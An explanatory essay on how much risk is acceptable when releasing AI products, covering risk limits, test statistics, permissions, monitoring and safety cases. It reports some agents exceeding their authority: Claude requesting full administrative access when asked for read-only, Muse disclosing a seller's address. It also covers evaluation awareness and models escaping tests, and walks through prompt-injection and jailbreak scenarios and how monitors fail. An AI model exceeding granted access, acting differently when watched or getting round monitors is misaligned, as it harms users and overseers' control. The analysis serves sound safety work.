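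Neither line is an automatic veto. Under its guidance, HSE's policy was not to force operators to reduce a purely societal risk, one where the only concern was the number of people who might die together. The Dutch line is a reference value, and officials may accept a risk above it for the sake of the economy or the energy transition, according to the South Holland executive's decision paper, *Beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet* (2023). They have rarely, if ever, had to make that decision, because extra safety measures usually brought the risk down first.

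National law stopped requiring the Dutch calculation in January 2024. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note by the safety specialists' network Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, explains that an evaluation found the curve didn't match how officials and citizens think about risk. The new law relies more on maps of where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Crowded and heavily industrial South Holland chose to keep using the calculation alongside the maps.

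The Dutch also live with flood risks far greater than they would allow from a chemical plant. Jonkman and colleagues estimated that the flood risk in IJsselmonde, a district near Rotterdam, would pass only if the limit were 150/N², which is 150,000 times more lenient than the industrial limit. A country can more easily refuse permission for a chemical plant than move a district. A new AI model is more like the plant, since nobody depends on it yet.

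### Whether anyone could check such a limit for AI

No developer could demonstrate a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Five safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would all fail together with a chance of 10⁻¹⁵, but only if their failures were independent. If there is even a 1 in a million chance that one trick defeats all five, the combined risk is at least 1 in a million, and adding a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would not help. For the same reason, a developer could not show that it meets the British limit of 1 in 100 million.

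Chemical engineers have this problem too, even though they have much better data. Jonkman and colleagues report that the calculated danger zones around Dutch plants varied by orders of magnitude depending on the analyst's judgment and choice of model. The authorities responded by requiring a single model. This made the results comparable and harder to manipulate, but it left less room for information about each site, and the required model could still be wrong.

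A numerical limit is still useful for showing that a risk is too high, but not for showing that it is low enough. If the best estimate for the biology model is 1 in 10,000, the model would fail the British test even if the true risk were a thousand times lower. An estimate of 1 in 200 million would narrowly pass, but nobody should trust it to within a factor of two.

The AI developers have specified how much harm counts as severe, but not what probability of that harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore gives a score of zero on fully quantitative risk tolerance to a framework that uses OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

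*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each developer commit to a maximum probability for each level of harm. Its example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This figure only illustrates the format, but it is far looser than the aviation limit the paper also cites, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

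Developers can't measure a model's yearly probability of causing harm directly, so one proposal is to translate it into things they can measure. Experts might estimate which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by 10 percentage points. Those tasks become a test. The developer then sets a score on the test that calls for stronger safeguards, and a minimum performance that the safeguards must reach. If they can't reach it, development stops. The weak point is the experts' estimate, because if it is wrong by a factor of ten, that error carries through to the test and both thresholds.

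Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They see value in stating a maximum risk because it makes it harder for a company to wait for the results before deciding how much risk is acceptable, and because it helps direct safety spending to where it does the most good. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine whether a model is released, and they worry that a hard limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They also think regulators have more right than companies to set the limits.

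This seems the better use of the numbers for now. A company that has written down "1 in 100 million" at least has to explain why its capability threshold is consistent with that figure, and outsiders can challenge the explanation. Somebody would also have to divide the total acceptable risk among developers, because twenty models that each carry a 1 in 100 million risk together carry a risk of about 1 in 5 million.

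A design rule may be easier to check than a probability that nobody can verify. Ziosi and colleagues mention the safety goal "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An inspector can check whether one misheard number is enough for an insulin product to kill a patient. The rule is much harder to apply to a biology model, because one successful jailbreak may be the only failure an attacker needs.

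### The argument that irreversible harm should block a release

If the probabilities can't be verified, perhaps some harms should block a release without any calculation. HSE takes a position close to this when it says that society finds certain risks unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". For an AI model, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The release opens a credible route to a harm so large and lasting that nobody could reverse it or make up for it.
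2. Once the harm happens, lessons and repairs come too late.
3. Waiting keeps both options open. A company that holds a model back can release it next year, but a company that releases it may be unable to undo the consequences.
4. Nobody can show that the probability is low enough to ignore.
5. The people who would be harmed have not agreed to the risk.
6. Therefore the company should block the release until it has closed the route, whatever the expected benefits.

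The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If everyone knew the chance was 1 in 100 billion, few people would want to block the release, even though the other premises would still be true. The third premise depends on how the company releases the model. The company can switch off a model it hosts, but it can't recall published weights, so the argument is strongest against publishing them.

Critics object that the conclusion would block everything. Somebody can always imagine a way for a chatbot to contribute to a war, perhaps by mistranslating a diplomat's message. If a one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people were enough to block deployment, no chatbot could be released, although the expected toll is less than one hundredth of a death. The rule would also contradict itself, because holding the chatbot back might have a one in a trillion chance of disaster too, for instance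 if it would have helped a doctor recognise the first case of a new plague.

The best reply relies on the word "credible" in the first premise. Someone who wants to block a release should have to describe the route step by step and give evidence that the model can perform the important steps. The biology model passes this test if experts have watched it guide people through the difficult parts of making a pathogen, but the mistranslating chatbot does not. Google DeepMind sets its critical capability levels in a similar way. This reply concedes that probability is relevant, since calling a route credible means roughly judging it likely enough to matter.

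The other serious objection is that people would die because of the delay. Suppose the biology model would speed up vaccine research enough to save 2,000 lives a year, and closing the dangerous route would take six months. Waiting would then mean 1,000 deaths that the model could have prevented. If the company instead released the model now and ran it for five years, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the average would be 500 deaths. On averages alone, the company should release the model immediately, even if six months of work would remove the risk completely. Irreversibility can't distinguish the two harms either, because the deaths of patients during the delay are as permanent as deaths from an attack.

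Defenders of the rule can answer that the calculation relies on a guess about the risk. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the average toll over five years is about 5,000 deaths and the delay is clearly worth it. Vaccine researchers may be able to estimate the 2,000 lives to within a factor of two or three, while estimates of the attack could easily be off by a factor of ten. A society can also keep functioning through 1,000 extra deaths from disease, but a million deaths in one attack could bring down the hospitals and laboratories that would otherwise limit the damage.

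The company could also give the model only to a few dozen vaccine laboratories during those six months, which might save most of the 1,000 lives while keeping the model away from nearly all attackers.

These replies justify blocking a release by default and making the developer prove that it has closed the route, but they don't justify blocking it "whatever the expected benefits". If vetted access were impossible and the evidence for the 2,000 lives were strong, a rule that ignored those lives would be hard to defend to the patients. HSE's framework allows for exceptional reasons, and a rule for AI should probably do the same, with the burden of proof on whoever claims the exception.

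### Small harms that add up

Many failures fall between trivial and catastrophic. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, it can expect one death per century. If it sells 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths a year, which the public may well refuse to accept even though each car is just as safe.

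AI products can grow this way in months. With a hundred times its original use and the same failure rate, the e-mail assistant would have 3,650 uncaught hijackings a year, causing $18.25 million in losses. A manager who accepted the losses at the original scale did not necessarily accept these, which is another reason to tie an acceptance to a yearly ceiling, like the pensions agency's 75 harmful messages. HSE similarly notes that low individual risks can add up to an unacceptable total across the population.

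The medical assistant's 100 deaths a year are more than most industrial disasters cause. They may still be a risk to manage, because the deaths produce evidence and the maker can stop the product partway through. With an automatic suspension after ten deaths, for example, the product would be stopped in about five weeks at the expected rate. But if nobody detects and counts the deaths, the suspension won't happen, and the main reason for tolerating small harms more than a catastrophe no longer applies.

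### Harms concentrated on a few people

An average can also look low because most users face no danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a companion chatbot has 20 million users and contributes to ten deaths a year. The average annual risk is 1 in 2 million, which is inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. But if all ten deaths are among the chatbot's one million users under 18, that group's risk is 1 in 100,000. If all ten are among 50,000 minors who were already in a mental health crisis, the risk for those minors is 1 in 5,000, twice HSE's limit for the public.

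In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million. The Health and Safety Executive still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, the new Dutch law has a separate category for buildings such as hospitals and primary schools, whose occupants can't get themselves to safety.

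The chatbot's usefulness to adults does not justify a 1 in 5,000 risk to children in crisis. The company could keep the product available to adults and block minors until it has fixed the failure, but only if it can tell which users are minors. If its age checks miss half of them, 25,000 of the 50,000 minors in crisis would still be using the chatbot at the same risk, and the company would have a strong reason to withhold the companion feature from everyone.

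## When limited permissions and monitoring are enough

Developers more often release a feature with limited permissions, monitoring or both than withhold it entirely. A permission limit caps the harm from a single failure, even if no one notices it. Monitoring reduces harm only if a person or program detects the failure and stops it before the damage is done.

### What a permission is worth

The e-mail assistant had 36.5 uncaught failures a year at $5,000 each, or $182,500 in total. Suppose its developer lets it make payments, and a hijacked assistant can send $5 million to a criminal's account. The yearly loss rises to $182.5 million, even though the model and its failure rate haven't changed.

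| What the assistant may do | Invented harm per failure | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Write drafts | $100 | $3,650 |
| Send mail | $5,000 | $182,500 |
| Pay out up to $50,000 a day | $50,000 | $1.8 million |
| Pay out any amount | $5 million | $182.5 million |

To offset the risk added by the payment permission through improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the success rate of attacks a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%. The safeguards Anthropic tested on Opus 4.8 achieved about a sixtyfold reduction. The developer can instead remove the permission with ordinary code, which works from the first day.

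The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each action. If the assistant can pay at most $50,000 at a time but can make any number of payments, an attacker can still take $5 million in 100 payments. UpDoc has both kinds of limit, a cap on each dose change and a maximum dose set by the clinician.

Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access that its current task requires. This is harder to apply to agents because they often work through their users' accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized. For example, a finance director might give an agent her bank login and ask it to pay the electricity bill. The bank will accept any payment she could make herself, so the company needs a separate rule that allows the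 agent to pay only the electricity company, up to a set amount, that week.

An agent can also ask for too much access even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

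### Asking a person first

If a company finds a limit too restrictive, it can let the assistant prepare the action and have an employee approve it. But people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, but that figure alone proves little because most of the commands are harmless. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands,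 or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated alternative. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers, and real users may well do better. However, low stakes alone wouldn't explain why the catch rate fell as the sessions went on.

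If employees caught only 13.6% of the e-mail assistant's 365 yearly hijackings, with no filter, about 315 would get through instead of 36.5. At $5,000 each, the loss would be about $1.6 million, which a large developer could absorb. With unlimited payments, it would be about $1.6 billion. A bad e-mail may be easier to recognize than a bad command, but a developer that relies on employees' confirmation should measure how many hijackings they catch before it allows unlimited payments.

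Asking for approval less often might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Many of those rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the work rather than about safety, but the gap suggests that people read requests more carefully when they are infrequent and clearly matter. An assistant that asks twice a week, each time about a payment to a new recipient, will probably get more careful answers than one that asks 100 times a day.

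Anthropic's automated alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to check risky actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total only to just under 90%.

The checker did somewhat worse on mistakes from real work. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. The same system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake, which matters because users who are interrupted too often look for ways to turn the checks off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

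### Meta's Rule of Two

Designers can reserve confirmation for the combinations of permissions that most need it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule for prompt injection. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as mail from strangers.
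- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can steal a user's mail through the assistant only if a planted message reaches the assistant, the assistant can read the inbox, and the assistant can send the contents out. If the designer removes any one of these conditions, the theft fails even if the message fools the model completely.

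| Properties kept | How an e-mail assistant could work |
|---|---|
| A and B | It reads everything, but sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |
| A and C | It reads strangers' mail and sends replies, but only in a test environment with no real data |
| B and C | It reads the inbox and sends mail, but processes messages only from trusted senders |

Customers want a product that reads all mail and answers it unaided, and none of these quite does that. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent can sometimes switch properties during a session instead. For example, it might search the web freely, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal files.

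Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists several things it doesn't cover. An agent can satisfy it and still make its own mistakes, hold more privileges than it needs, or put false information from a planted message into a summary. The design that keeps A and B may depend on a person checking drafts, and Meta acknowledges that users can confirm a warning blindly. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks with nobody around to approve anything.

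In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) objected to treating the combination of A and C as safe. Suppose an agent moderates a public forum, reading strangers' posts and deleting spam. It has no private data, but a planted instruction could still make it delete every post. Willison's earlier warning about a "lethal trifecta", which helped inspire Meta's rule, concerned the theft of private data, and the rule works well against theft. But Meta's property C also includes changing things, and an attacker who wants to destroy something may not need private data. The forum's owner would need another limit, such as a maximum of 20 deletions an hour.

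Meta's own consumer agent, Muse, shows why developers are tempted to combine all three properties. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported on a man who had used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realizing that anyone was coming. To do this, the agent had to read a stranger's messages, know a private address and send replies. Under the Rule of Two, the seller or another reliable check should have approved the message containing the address. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority the seller had already given it.

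### Stopping a failure in time

Whether monitoring can prevent the harm that permissions still allow depends largely on how quickly that harm occurs. Let *d* be the probability that the monitor detects a failure, *r* the response time from the start of the failure until it stops, and *t* the mean time until harm occurs. If harm is equally likely in every second that the failure continues, the time to harm follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Then:

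**chance of stopping the failure in time = d × e^(−r/t)**

The chance that no harm has occurred by the time the stop takes effect is e^(−r/t), where *e* is about 2.718. If the response takes as long as the mean time to harm, that chance is 37%.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of failures and stopping the agent takes 35 seconds. An agent that has to explore a network before it can damage anything might take ten minutes on average, which gives about an 85% chance of stopping it in time. An agent that already has the mail open and can press "send" might take ten seconds on average, which lowers the chance to about 3% at the same detection rate.

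The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix, once OpenAI marks a job for stopping, the system refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay comes from a cache in the authorization process, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This design is sensible because a fault in the safeguard stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

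The 35 seconds start at the halt order, so detecting the problem and deciding what to do take additional time. The system covers research computing, and OpenAI has other ways to shut down its public services. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of automated monitoring that come before the human response. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the alert took the full 30 minutes, and staff then used all of their 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the response would take an hour and 35 seconds.

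| Response time | Mean time to harm | Chance of stopping it, with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 10 minutes | 85% |
| 35 seconds | 10 seconds | 3% |
| 1 hour 35 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 1 hour 35 seconds | 1 day | 86% |

Many alerts will get a quicker response than that. Still, the table shows that a fast halt button achieves little if people take an hour to decide to press it. To stop 80% of failures with 90% detection, the whole response can take only about 12% of the mean time to harm. That is 71 seconds if the mean is ten minutes. If the mean is ten seconds, it is just over one second, which is too short for human review.

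The average time to harm can also mislead. Suppose half of the failures cause harm after ten seconds on average and the other half after 20 minutes. The mean is about ten minutes, but the chance of stopping a failure within 35 seconds is only 45%, because nearly all the fast ones cause harm before they can be stopped. A developer should therefore estimate the time to harm separately for each thing the product can do.

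Slowing the harm down is often easier than speeding up the response. If ordinary code holds every payment to a new recipient for a day, no money can leave before then, and the exponential assumption no longer applies. If the company responds within the day, it will stop every bad payment it detects, which is 90% of them. Auto mode also delays each action, but for a shorter time, until the checker has decided.

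Some harm builds up over many actions, and a check on each action may miss it. OpenAI makes this point about models that work on their own for hours, days or weeks. For example, an agent might give 2,000 customers a $50 discount each over three days. Each discount looks normal and is within the agent's authority, but together they cost $100,000. The developer has to monitor the running total or cap it.

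Monitoring can also prevent repeats after the first harm. Suppose somebody finds an attack that works on the e-mail assistant and uses it against 365 customers in one day, or one every four minutes. If the developer notices and blocks the attack after an hour, about 15 customers have been hit. At $5,000 each, they lose $75,000, and the other 350 customers are spared losses of about $1.75 million. If the assistant could make unlimited payments, those 15 failures would cost $75 million. A developer can rely on monitoring if it can tolerate the failures that happen before the monitoring takes effect, which depends largely on the assistant's permissions.

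### When these tools fail

Limited permissions and monitoring don't work well against information leaks. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and a company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked address. When Anthropic graded harmful actions by its coding agent from 0 to 10, deleting rows from a live database rated a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rated a 10. A leak takes seconds, and the damage may come a year later, somewhere no monitor covers. Anthropic therefore designed the agent's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

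This problem is most serious for the biology model. If the developer discovers the next morning that someone received instructions for making a pathogen, it can ban the account and call the police, but the person still has the instructions.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer's response time is effectively infinite, so the formula gives monitoring zero chance of stopping a failure. Whoever runs a copy also decides what that copy is allowed to do. A release that depends on permissions or monitoring is therefore safe only while the developer runs the model or can hold whoever runs it to the same rules.

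Users may also widen a product's permissions after the review. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a typed command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

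A few such users can account for most of the total loss. Suppose the e-mail assistant can't make payments by default, but one customer in 1,000 switches on unlimited payments. If attackers target all customers equally, the expected loss doubles from the original review's $182,500 a year to about $365,000. If one customer in ten switches them on, the loss is about $18.4 million, a hundred times the original figure. The reviewer should assess the widest setting that a customer can choose, unless the developer locks it. Anthropic partly locks its settings by ignoring very broad rules while auto mode is on, but those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

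Finally, a safeguard adds little protection if whatever makes the model fail makes the safeguard fail as well.

### A test for the worst permitted action

A reviewer can start by identifying the worst thing the product is permitted to do. "Permitted" here means everything that the controls outside the model allow. If the only thing preventing an action is the model's training, the reviewer should count the action as permitted, because training is the part that sometimes fails. The reviewer can then ask four questions about that action:

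1. Is it bounded? The reviewer should be able to name the largest loss from one failure, and from all the failures that could happen before somebody intervenes.
2. Is it visible? Someone with the power to act must find out about it, and the reviewer should know how soon.
3. Is it stoppable? The response must be much faster than the harm, or the product must hold the action until someone or something has checked it.
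4. Is it repairable? The company must be able to restore what the victim lost, or at least pay for it.

If all four answers are yes, limited permissions and monitoring are probably enough, and the developer can release the product without waiting for a better model. If the worst possible harm is small enough, one of the other answers can be no. For example, if the worst outcome is a misleading summary that wastes $100 of an employee's time, nobody needs to be able to stop it within seconds. But if nothing limits the possible harm, even good monitoring isn't enough, because it will miss some failures.

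An e-mail assistant that can pay out up to $50,000 a day passes if the company holds each payment to a new recipient for a day, alerts its finance staff to it, and insures against the remaining losses. If the assistant could make unlimited payments immediately, it would fail on the first question and probably on the third.

The medical assistant is harder to judge, even though it only writes text. A wrong dose can kill a patient who follows it, the maker may never hear about the death, and nobody can undo it. Using a fixed calculation with a maximum dose, as UpDoc does, greatly reduces the harm a wrong dose can do, but an assistant that answers any medical question has no such limit.

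Any version of the biology model that might give a stranger working instructions for a pathogen fails the test. The harm could not be usefully limited or repaired, and a monitor that reads the answer after the user does would be too late to prevent it. The developer can still give access only to laboratories it has vetted, or use a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The decision then depends on how often the vetting and the filter fail.

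## How much evidence a release needs when failures are rare

A good filter's failure rate is hard to measure by testing, because testers may send thousands of dangerous requests without getting one through. The true rate might then be zero, or high enough to cause thousands of failures a day once the product is in wide use.

### What a clean test run proves

If each test has the same chance *p* of a failure and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* that would still give a clean run 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a simple answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3:

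**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean tests**

| Clean tests | Upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which puts an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate. If the pensions agency's 50,000 planted messages resembled those scenarios, nearly 1,200 could still succeed.

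The bound is a pessimistic figure, not a forecast. A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a central estimate of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or about 3,300 failures a day after 3,000 clean tests. Even this estimate assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before testing, which is pessimistic for a product that engineers designed not to fail.

Thirty million tests may be affordable if a program can grade them, because at one cent each they cost $300,000. If a pharmacist has to check each dose for $5, they cost $150 million. Even one wrong dose in 3,000 tests raises the bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. If engineers then change the model to fix the error, the earlier results no longer fully apply to the new version.

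### Why the bound is optimistic

The calculation treats every future use as a random draw from the same pool as the tests, but attackers choose their requests. If one request in 30 million got past a filter, AISI's experts would have had to send about 1,200 requests a second to find one by chance in seven hours. People who study each refusal and adjust the next request need far fewer attempts, and once they find a request that works, they can send it again.

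Tests can also be less independent than they look. If a tester rewords 30 attacks in 100 ways each, and the filter handles all versions of an attack alike, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 30. The bound is then roughly 10%.

Real use differs from tests even without an attacker. Doctors might write the medical assistant's test questions in full sentences, while patients dictate theirs and misspell the drug names. If 5% of 10 million daily questions are of a kind the tests left out, and the assistant gets one in 500 of those wrong, it gives 1,000 wrong answers a day. Running more of the same tests would never reveal these errors.

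Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### From test results to a safety case

A developer can draw stronger conclusions from its tests by combining them with knowledge of the design. Suppose a reference table checks every dose that the medical assistant writes. If the assistant and the table each pass 3,000 tests without a failure, each has an upper bound on its failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million uses. Establishing that bound by testing the whole product would take three million tests. But somebody has to argue that the failures are independent, because a drug missing from both the training data and the table would make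 both fail.

A safety case sets out such arguments in writing. British regulators first introduced it formally for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. It has five main ingredients:

- The claim names the system, the setting and usually the period for which the system is safe enough.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The evidence includes test results, design records and incident reports.
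- The challenges are the ways in which the argument could be wrong, with the developer's answers.
- The risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

Developers are most tempted to skip the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A model's failure in 200 hacking exercises, for example, supports that claim only if someone can explain why an attacker with better tools and more time would fail too.

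### A short safety case for the biology model

The following simple case for the hosted biology model uses invented evidence. Its main claim is that over the next six months the model will not give a novice enough help to make a known pathogen.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | Staff removed the most sensitive papers from its training data | It answers 30% of hard laboratory questions, against 60% for an unfiltered version | It may work out the missing steps or look them up |
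| The filter stops dangerous answers | It reads each answer before the user does | None of 3,000 dangerous requests got through | Specialists later found a universal jailbreak in seven hours |
| Jailbreaks do not last | Staff investigate suspicious accounts and repair the filter | Staff closed all 30 jailbreaks in a drill within three days | Up to about 10% could still escape notice |
| Three days of access is too short | Novices need help for weeks as their experiments go wrong | In a harmless trial, 40 volunteers who lost access after three days did no better than people without the model | An attacker can ask everything on the first day and save the answers |

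The case is weakest in the last row. The filter and the monitoring reduce how many people get dangerous help and for how long, but once someone has a working jailbreak, the claim depends on three days being too short to get the help they need. The volunteers had no reason to collect answers before they needed them, whereas an attacker who expects to lose the account would ask in advance what to do if each step fails.

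The company should therefore spend its next month on a new trial in which volunteers know that their access will end, because another million filter tests would not address the problem. If those volunteers do much better, the main claim fails and the chief executive, as risk owner, should not accept the case for general release. The company could instead write a narrower case for release to vetted laboratories.

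### Developers' safety cases and those of older industries

Feakins and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but they justify a new aircraft mainly by the engineering decisions that made a crash less likely. Feakins and colleagues think an AI developer's case should likewise begin with choices about training data and model design.

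They also warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made, drawing on Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan. They disagree with researchers who think a developer's organisational culture matters mainly for less capable systems. They think a more capable and opaque model needs a more careful organisation around it.

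The paper's criticism of timing is persuasive, but its own weapons example shows how much work is left. The example covers filtered data, training from human feedback and further safety training, and ends with the risk owner accepting that the model may flatter users more, but it never estimates the remaining weapons risk. The paper also compares methods without giving evidence that a fuller safety case would have prevented a particular AI failure.

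Other researchers question the use of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may well stop collecting evidence once it has enough to support its argument. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI.

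OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which treat full safety cases as an aspiration, respond to several of these worries. They apply before the company starts or continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. As the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes the procedure, a second team member looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. A senior leader is directly responsible for the case, and the company counts this in performance reviews. If staff discover something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, they must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

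Giving each reviewer a veto makes it more likely that a release with a fatal flaw will be stopped. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting the flaw, and judged independently, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. They would do worse if they all relied on the same misleading summary or felt the same pressure to meet a launch date.

There is reason to worry about the pressure to release on time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned about security months before the company's models escaped their tests, and that executives told them testing had to go as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, later resigned and called for the same rigour as at a nuclear plant, according to The News International's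 *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to dissent. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

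### Who has to prove what

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an objector can't show that the medical assistant is dangerous, and its developer can't show that it fails less than once a day. The product is therefore released if the objector has the burden of proof and held back if the developer does.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the logs and the money for tests, and it profits from the release. If objectors had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances of approval by testing less. Medical device makers already carry this burden at the FDA, which accepts more uncertainty where patients have few alternatives.

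No finite number of tests can rule out every failure, so an objector can always ask for more. Developers therefore need to know how much evidence is enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold. The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on developers, but leaves open where the threshold lies and how a developer would show that its safeguards are adequate.

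How strong the proof should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *B* be the loss from wrongly blocking a safe product, *H* the loss from wrongly releasing an unsafe one, and *p* the chance that the product is unsafe. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, and releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Releasing is better when:

***p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)**

| Product | Cost of wrongly blocking (invented) | Cost of wrongly releasing (invented) | Release if the chance that it is unsafe is below |
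|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail assistant that only writes drafts | $1 million | $200,000 | 83% |
| Medical assistant | $10 million | $90 million | 10% |
| Biology model | $100 million | $1 trillion | 0.01% |

The objector would need strong evidence to stop the drafting assistant's release. The biology model's developer would have to be 99.99% sure of its safety case, which is hard to imagine when one row of it rests on evidence from 40 volunteers. Vetted access reduces the harm if the safety case is wrong, so the developer can release the model with less certainty.

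### When a delay is worth its price

A company that can't meet the standard today can wait and collect more evidence. Suppose an e-mail assistant with a payment feature has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $50 million. A month of testing would find the flaw 80% of the time. The testing costs $2.5 million in lost benefits and testers' pay and prevents an expected loss of $4 million, so it is worthwhile unless repairs are very expensive. If the testing finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to about 2%. A second month of equally good testing would still cost $2.5 million but prevent less than $1 million in expected losses, so the company should release the feature after the first month.

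By this calculation, a short delay can be worthwhile even when a long one is not. In the earlier example, a six-month repair to the biology model would lead to 1,000 deaths by delaying vaccine research but would prevent an expected 500, so on averages alone it was not worthwhile.

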